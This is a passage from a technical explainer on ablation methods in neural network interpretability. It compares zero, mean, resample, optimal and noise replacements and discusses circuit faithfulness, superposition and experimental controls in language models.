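| The code is distributed | Loss grows with the number of parts removed, largely regardless of which | No further loss |
| A is irrelevant | A adds nothing to the harm of any other lesion | No further loss |

Removing two components together exposes a loss whether the second was a copy of the first or compensated for its removal. Freezing the second component's output at its pre-damage value tells these cases apart, because it prevents compensation but leaves a copy doing the same work as before. However, freezing a counterweight, a component that had been opposing the removed one, also exposes a loss. An experimenter who suspects compensation therefore needs both tests, and should hold normalisation fixed.

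To distinguish copies from a distributed code, the experimenter can enlarge the lesion step by step and check single items, as with localist networks.

Irrelevance is the hardest explanation to establish because it must hold for every possible joint lesion. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three, and random sampling may miss the ones that matter. Wang and colleagues found this when they tested whether the 26 heads they had identified accounted for the whole name task. They removed the same heads from this 26-head circuit and from the full model, then compared the results. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced only small differences, but a search that added heads one at a time to maximize the difference found sets for which it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original margin.

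## Choosing an ablation method for a modern network

An experimenter who disables part of a network, such as a unit or an attention head, has to choose what to disable and what to replace its output with, because later parts of the network still need an input. Modellers of brain injury who removed units replaced their output with zero by default. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks produce their outputs, also use several other replacements, and the choice can determine whether a set of components seems to be enough for a task.

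### Five replacements for one output

The output of any network component, such as a unit, an attention head or a whole layer, on an input x can be written as m + v(x), where m is the component's average output over many inputs and v(x) is the part that varies from one input to the next. For example, if a component outputs a single number, and its values on five equally common inputs are 3, 4, 4, 5 and 14, then m is 6 and the values of v are −3, −2, −2, −1 and +8.

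Five kinds of ablation are common. The last column of this table gives the average distance between the normal output and its replacement:

| Ablation | What replaces the output | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 6.0 |
| Mean | 6 | 3.2 |
| Resample | The output on one of the five inputs, chosen at random | 3.7 |
| Optimal | 4, the constant that does least harm | 2.4 |
| Noise | The normal output plus random values with a standard deviation of 2 | 1.6 |

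Zero ablation removes both a component's mean output, m, and the part that varies with the input, v. Mean ablation removes only v, so the rest of the network still receives m. Resample ablation replaces v with its value from another input. Noise ablation removes neither, but adds random noise to the output.

Li and Janson introduced optimal ablation, the newest of the five methods, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024). The best constant in the example is the median, because the table measures harm as an average distance. In a real network, the harm is the change in the model's predictions. Li and Janson find the constant by starting from the mean and adjusting it in small steps, as in training.

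Optimal ablation never does more harm than resampling. Resampling amounts to trying many constants and averaging the harm, and the best constant can't do more harm than the average. Zero and mean ablation each use one particular constant, so they can't do less harm than optimal ablation. Adding noise can do less harm, because a noisy output still carries information about the input. With a standard deviation of 2, the output on the fifth input would still stand out from the others.

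If harm is the average squared change and s² is the variance of v, the harm is m² + s² for zero ablation, s² for mean ablation and 2s² for resampling. In the example, these are 52.4, 16.4 and 32.8. Zero and mean ablation are nearly the same when a component's average output is close to zero, and resampling does more harm than zeroing when s² exceeds m². These formulas are only a guide because later layers transform the output in complicated ways, but they explain several of the experimental results.

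Pochinkov (2024) proposed "peak ablation", which replaces a unit's activation with its most common value, 4 in the example. Counterfactual ablation is a form of resampling in which the replacement comes from a prompt that differs from the original only in the respect under study, such as the same sentence about Mary and John with other names.

### Where the older lesions fit

Removing a unit is zero ablation. This removes the unit's mean activation m as well as the variation v around it, so each unit that receives its output loses a constant input that its bias may have been set to balance. Mean ablation would avoid this by keeping m.

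Severing connections corresponds to masking single weights or, on a larger scale, cutting the path from one component, A, to another, B. To cut this path in a transformer, the experimenter changes A's contribution only in the copy of the residual stream that B reads.

Activation noise is the same as noise ablation. Weight scaling is similar to turning a component's output up or down. For example, Park, Jeong and Kang (*Thinking Sparks!*, 2025) halved the output of a group of attention heads in a small mathematics model. The model's score on one competition fell from 13.3% to 3.3%, while its scores on two other tests rose.

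Weight noise has no standard counterpart in interpretability, although the picture-naming experiments on LLaVA used it. The closest everyday equivalent is the rounding error from quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. If the permitted values are a distance d apart, rounding moves each weight by at most d/2, and typically by about 0.29d. The error then stays in place, as weight noise does, but rounding moves a given weight the same way every time, so researchers can't repeat the lesion with new random values and average the results.

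### What to disable

The size of the ablated part can matter more than what replaces it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) estimated which parts of five language models contribute most to each of six tasks, including addition and science questions. For each task, the researchers zeroed the parts that ranked highly on at least half of its prompts. They then compared the loss in accuracy with the average loss on the same task when they zeroed the parts selected for the other tasks.

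When lesions removed whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, a task lost only 0.7 percentage points more from its own lesion than from the other tasks' lesions. When they removed individual feed-forward units, the difference was 29.4 points. With mean ablation instead of zero ablation, the differences were 1.6 and 36.1 points. An experimenter who removed only whole heads and blocks would conclude that the tasks use the same parts of the network, while one who removed units would conclude that they use largely separate parts.

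Both conclusions are partly right. The sets of heads and blocks for different tasks overlapped heavily, and in the one model that Li and Subramani examined closely, the shared members were mostly feed-forward blocks. The sets of units for different tasks hardly overlapped, but they also left out most of the units the model used on any one prompt. The units that recurred across a task's prompts made up about 4% of the units that mattered on a typical prompt, compared with 89% for heads and blocks.

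#### Superposition

Li and Subramani suggest superposition as one reason for the overlap. A feature is some property of the input, such as being written in French, and a layer in superposition represents more features than it has units. Each feature has its own direction, a fixed pattern of activity over many units, and the directions overlap. This is distributed representation in the sense of the 1986 volumes, and Elhage and colleagues described it in modern networks in 2022. If two tasks use different features in the same block, removing the block harms both.

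Removing a single unit does not isolate a feature that is spread across many units. Suppose a layer has 100 units and several hundred features, and each feature's pattern has a value of +0.1 or −0.1 in every unit. Removing one unit weakens every feature by 1%. The alternative is to remove a feature's direction by subtracting the layer's activity along it. This eliminates that feature and weakens each of the others by about 1% on average, if their patterns are unrelated.

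The experimenter has to find the direction first, usually with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a few active features out of a large set. When Li and Subramani tried this in Gemma-2-2B, lesions of features were about as specific to their task as lesions of units, with gaps of 28.3% and 29.7% of the model's normal accuracy, and the features were only slightly more consistent from prompt to prompt. The autoencoder may have found the wrong directions, since sparse autoencoders are known to split one feature into several or merge parts of different ones. Another possible explanation is that a large set of units can single out a task even when no single unit does.

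#### Paths and weights

Cutting paths is more precise than removing whole components, and it can give a different result. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small by disabling every head outside it, and found that it kept 87% of the model's normal margin between the two names. They had defined the circuit as a set of heads and specific paths between them, but their test left the other paths between those heads intact. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* (2024) reports a second test that cut those paths too. The margin averaged close to 150% of normal, so the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the complete model does. An average above 100% means that the lesion also removed something that normally reduces the margin, not that the circuit is better.

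Some recent work ablates parts of the weights themselves. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) looks for the weights through which fine-tuning, a later round of training, changed a model's behaviour. It replaces weights with their values from before fine-tuning, one of the operations Small listed in 1991. The method learns a score for every weight. At each step it draws a random number k, leaves roughly the k highest-scoring weights alone, replaces the rest and adjusts the scores to improve the result. Because k varies, a single ranking works for lesions of any size. In a version of Llama with 8 billion weights, restoring 1% of them was enough to remove the behaviour under study while the model kept its other abilities. This kind of lesion shows what fine-tuning added, but not what the weight contributed before that.

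### When the replacement changes the answer

Experimenters can disable a set of components to test whether the network needs it, or disable everything else to test whether the set is enough on its own. The choice of values to replace the disabled components' outputs matters much more in the second test.

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, ran both tests with the same components in a model the size of GPT-2 small. He had identified the components by how much each contributes to the predicted word's score.

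| Test | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components disabled: prediction changes | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Only these components kept: prediction survives | 33% | 5% | 3% |

In the first test, the three methods agree to within seven points, because a large contribution to the word's score disappears whichever value replaces it. In the second, zeroing makes the circuit look several times as good as the other methods do. Oskin's explanation is that most of what the model writes at a given position lowers the score of the word it eventually predicts. In this model, these negative contributions typically add up to twenty times the net increase in the word's score. Zeroing everything outside the circuit also removes the negative contributions there, so the word's score can end up higher than in the intact model. Using means or resampled outputs leaves much of the negative contribution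 in place.

The second test also replaces nearly all of the model's 46,080 components, whereas the first replaces only a small set, so any side effects of replacement can build up far more in the second.

*Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* gives another example, a circuit in the model Pythia-2.8B that identifies an athlete's sport. The circuit worked when the experimenters replaced the paths outside it with means, but it failed on every prompt when they used resampled values. Replacing everything in the model with means reduces its accuracy to chance, which is one third because there are three sports. Resampling instead supplies information about an athlete who plays a different sport, so the model is always wrong.

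*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found that scores from the second test varied more under zero ablation. In a Llama model with 3 billion weights, one comparison set of heads kept 69.9% of the model's accuracy when zeros replaced all other heads. Zeroing that set instead reduced accuracy by only 5.6%. A high score for a set on its own can therefore reflect redundancy or the removal of interfering heads.

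#### Removing components: mostly stable

Most other checks of the first kind of test agree with Oskin's. Li and Subramani measured losses under zero and mean ablation and found that the two correlated at 0.97 for heads and blocks, and at 0.80 or 0.86 for units, depending on how they selected the units. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), disabling five heads of a Llama model lowered its score on school mathematics problems by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation.

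Agreement between zero and mean ablation isn't always informative, however. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two in seven families of models. In five of them the correlation between the losses was at least 0.988, but in Gemma it was 0.766 and in GPT-2 only 0.541. The five have average activations within about a ten-thousandth of zero, so the two lesions were nearly the same operation. GPT-2's averages are often well away from zero. The formulas m² + s² and s² predict this pattern, because they are nearly equal when m is close to zero. The weight-zeroing controls in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* had the same weakness.

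Counterfactual ablation makes a more demanding comparison. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, identified the 0.1% of feed-forward units that mattered most for each of 46 tasks, in four domains. They disabled one task's units and measured the fall in accuracy on the other tasks. These are the average falls, in percentage points, on tasks from the same domain in a model with 32 billion weights:

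| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Tasks from other domains lost less in every case, between 0.4 and 3.6 points. The main conclusion, that the domains depend on largely separate units, holds under all three methods, but the size of the effect varies. For physical reasoning, it is eight times as large with counterfactual values as with means, because counterfactual values push the model towards a particular wrong answer. The domain harmed most also changes, from language under zero ablation to formal reasoning under the other two methods.

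#### Swapping and zeroing disagree

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, found a component of GPT-2 small that looks minor under one ablation method and dominant under another. They divided the model into 24 groups, one for attention and one for the feed-forward network in each layer, and tested factual recall. The first feed-forward network ranked ninth in importance under zero ablation, but first when they swapped in its output from another prompt, which did 2.3 times as much harm as zeroing. For example, the model normally completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". When they swapped in the network's output from a prompt about where to find the Cologne Carnival, "Yahoo" fell from first place to 95th.

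Guo and colleagues conclude that this network carries content, in particular which relation the sentence is about, and that wrong content is worse than none. This fits the simple formulas, in which swapping does more harm than zeroing exactly when the varying part of the output outweighs the constant part. In the name task, however, zeroing the same component did more harm than swapping it. So the difference between the two lesions describes a component's role in one task, and neither lesion alone measures its importance.

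### Activity the network never normally has

The standard objection to ablation is that it creates internal states that never occurred in training. For example, if a unit's output was always between 3 and 14 during training, setting it to zero gives the later layers a value they never learned to handle. Any resulting drop in performance may come from the unfamiliar value rather than from the loss of the unit's contribution.

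Li and Janson sharpen the objection by splitting the harm into two parts. Deletion is the loss of the component's information about the input. Spoofing is the effect of false information in the replacement, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put it in a state that no input produces. All methods that ignore the input delete the same information, so any harm beyond that of optimal ablation, which uses the best constant, must come from spoofing. For the median head or feed-forward block in the name task, optimal ablation did 11% as much harm as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, spoofing causes most of the harm done by the older methods.

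Optimal ablation fits its constant to the prompts of one task, so the constant can supply whatever those prompts have in common, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. The ablation then leaves that part of the component's work undamaged. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* recommends zero ablation for a circuit that should include the decision to produce a name, and mean ablation for one that only has to choose between the names.

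One reply to the objection is to use more normal replacement values. The mean may not be one, because a component may never output its own mean, just as the component in the example never outputs 6. Peak ablation avoids this problem. Resampling also uses only real outputs, but it puts them in a context they don't belong to, so the combination may be abnormal even though each value is normal.

Guo and colleagues reduce the mismatch by taking the replacement from one of the ten most similar prompts, judged by the model's confidence and each layer's contribution. To detect lesions that go too far, they divide the average squared change in the model's score by twice the score's normal variance. Replacing the score with that of an unrelated prompt would give a value of 1. They don't interpret results above 1, because the lesion has then changed the score more than switching to an unrelated prompt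 would. No lesion in the factual recall task exceeded 1.

Oskin tested this objection. He found that about three quarters of what a layer adds to the residual stream is a fixed linear function of what it receives, whatever word comes next. He then replaced the components outside a circuit with this routine contribution instead of zeros. The smallest sets he found that could produce the predicted word had 18 components, compared with 16 when he used zeros. These figures exclude predictions that the background produced by itself, which made up about a quarter of the total when the background was the routine contribution. The small size of these sets is therefore not an artefact of zeroing, at least in this one small model. Which components belong in a set is less certain, because when he started another search from random components, a fifth of the resulting sets had no member in common with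 the original ones.

Another reply is that removing random components would also put the network in strange states, yet removing the same number at random usually does little. In Oskin's model, it changed the prediction at most 5% of the time. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because important components tend to have larger outputs, and zeroing a large output disturbs the network more. A stricter control would also match the size of the disturbance.

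For some purposes the objection doesn't apply. An engineer who wants to delete a block to make a model faster needs to know what happens when the block's output is zero, because the smaller model will be in that state. The same goes for hardware faults. Someone who studies how a network tolerates damage is also interested in abnormal states for their own sake.

### Matching the method to the question

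| Question | What to disable | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Can the network run without this part? | The part | Zero |
| Does the task use the way this part's output varies? | The part | Mean over prompts of the same task |
| How well could the model do without this part's information? | The part | Optimal constant |
| Does this part carry a particular fact, such as a name? | The part | Output from a prompt that differs only in that fact |
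| Does A affect the answer through B? | The path from A to B | Mean or counterfactual value |
| Does the model use this feature? | The feature's direction | Its mean value along that direction |
| Is this set enough for the task? | Everything else | Zero and resampled values, reported separately |
| What did later training add? | Weights that it changed | Their earlier values |
| How precise do the weights have to be? | All weights, or one layer's | Noise or rounding of increasing size |

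Mean ablation also requires a choice of inputs to average over. Averages from general web text remove nearly everything specific to a task, while averages from the task's own prompts preserve what those prompts share. The 87% figure for the name circuit corresponds to means over only about four prompts, and the score rises when the means cover more. Averages over so few prompts probably still push the model towards particular names.

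A finding deserves more confidence if it holds under two clearly different kinds of lesion. Zero and mean ablation are often too similar for this, because in many models they are almost the same. Zeroing and swapping are a better pair. For weights, a good pair is severing connections and adding noise, which harmed different categories in the networks of Guest and colleagues.

The finding should also hold at several severities. Han and colleagues varied the share of units they disabled from 0.05% to 5%. Tasks in the same domain always lost more than tasks in other domains, but the ratio of the losses fell from 13 to 2.6 as the lesions grew, because larger lesions included many less specialised units. Testing only one severity would have shown correctly which tasks lost more, but the ratio would have depended on the severity chosen.

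The score also needs care, because normalisation can raise every word's score after a lesion. Oskin therefore uses the predicted word's lead over the highest-scoring alternative. In some models, the raw score and the lead differed on whether a lesion had done harm up to 45% of the time. Small samples can also mislead. With 28 predictions, one kind of circuit seemed to preserve the answer much more often than a control set of equal size (54% against 32%), but with 150 predictions the control did better (65% against 60%).

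Random controls show how much of a loss comes simply from removing that many parts. The Llama model that lost about 40% on school mathematics without five selected heads lost 6% without five random ones. The difference was smaller in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. Replacing the selected 1% of units with their means lowered accuracy by 7.9%, and doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.8%, so only about two points are due to the selection. The random parts should be of the same type as the selected ones, as they were in Li and Subramani's experiments, because a feed-forward block usually contributes more than a head.

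One random set of units is not enough, especially with zeroing. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, the choice of units changed the results by about 5% with noise and 24% with one form of zeroing. With that much more variation, zeroing needs about twenty times as many random sets as noise for an equally precise average.

Parts selected for an unrelated task make a useful second control. Park and colleagues zeroed five to ten heads that they had linked to reasoning in a model with 1.5 billion weights. Its score on a 30-problem competition fell from 30% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. Zeroing heads linked to trivia questions instead reduced every score to zero. In a model with 7 billion weights, zeroing the reasoning heads raised the competition score from 40% to 53.3%, and zeroing the trivia heads raised it to 50%. The trivia heads in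 the smaller model may have included one that it needs for any text. Zeroing several random sets of heads would have shown how common such heads are.
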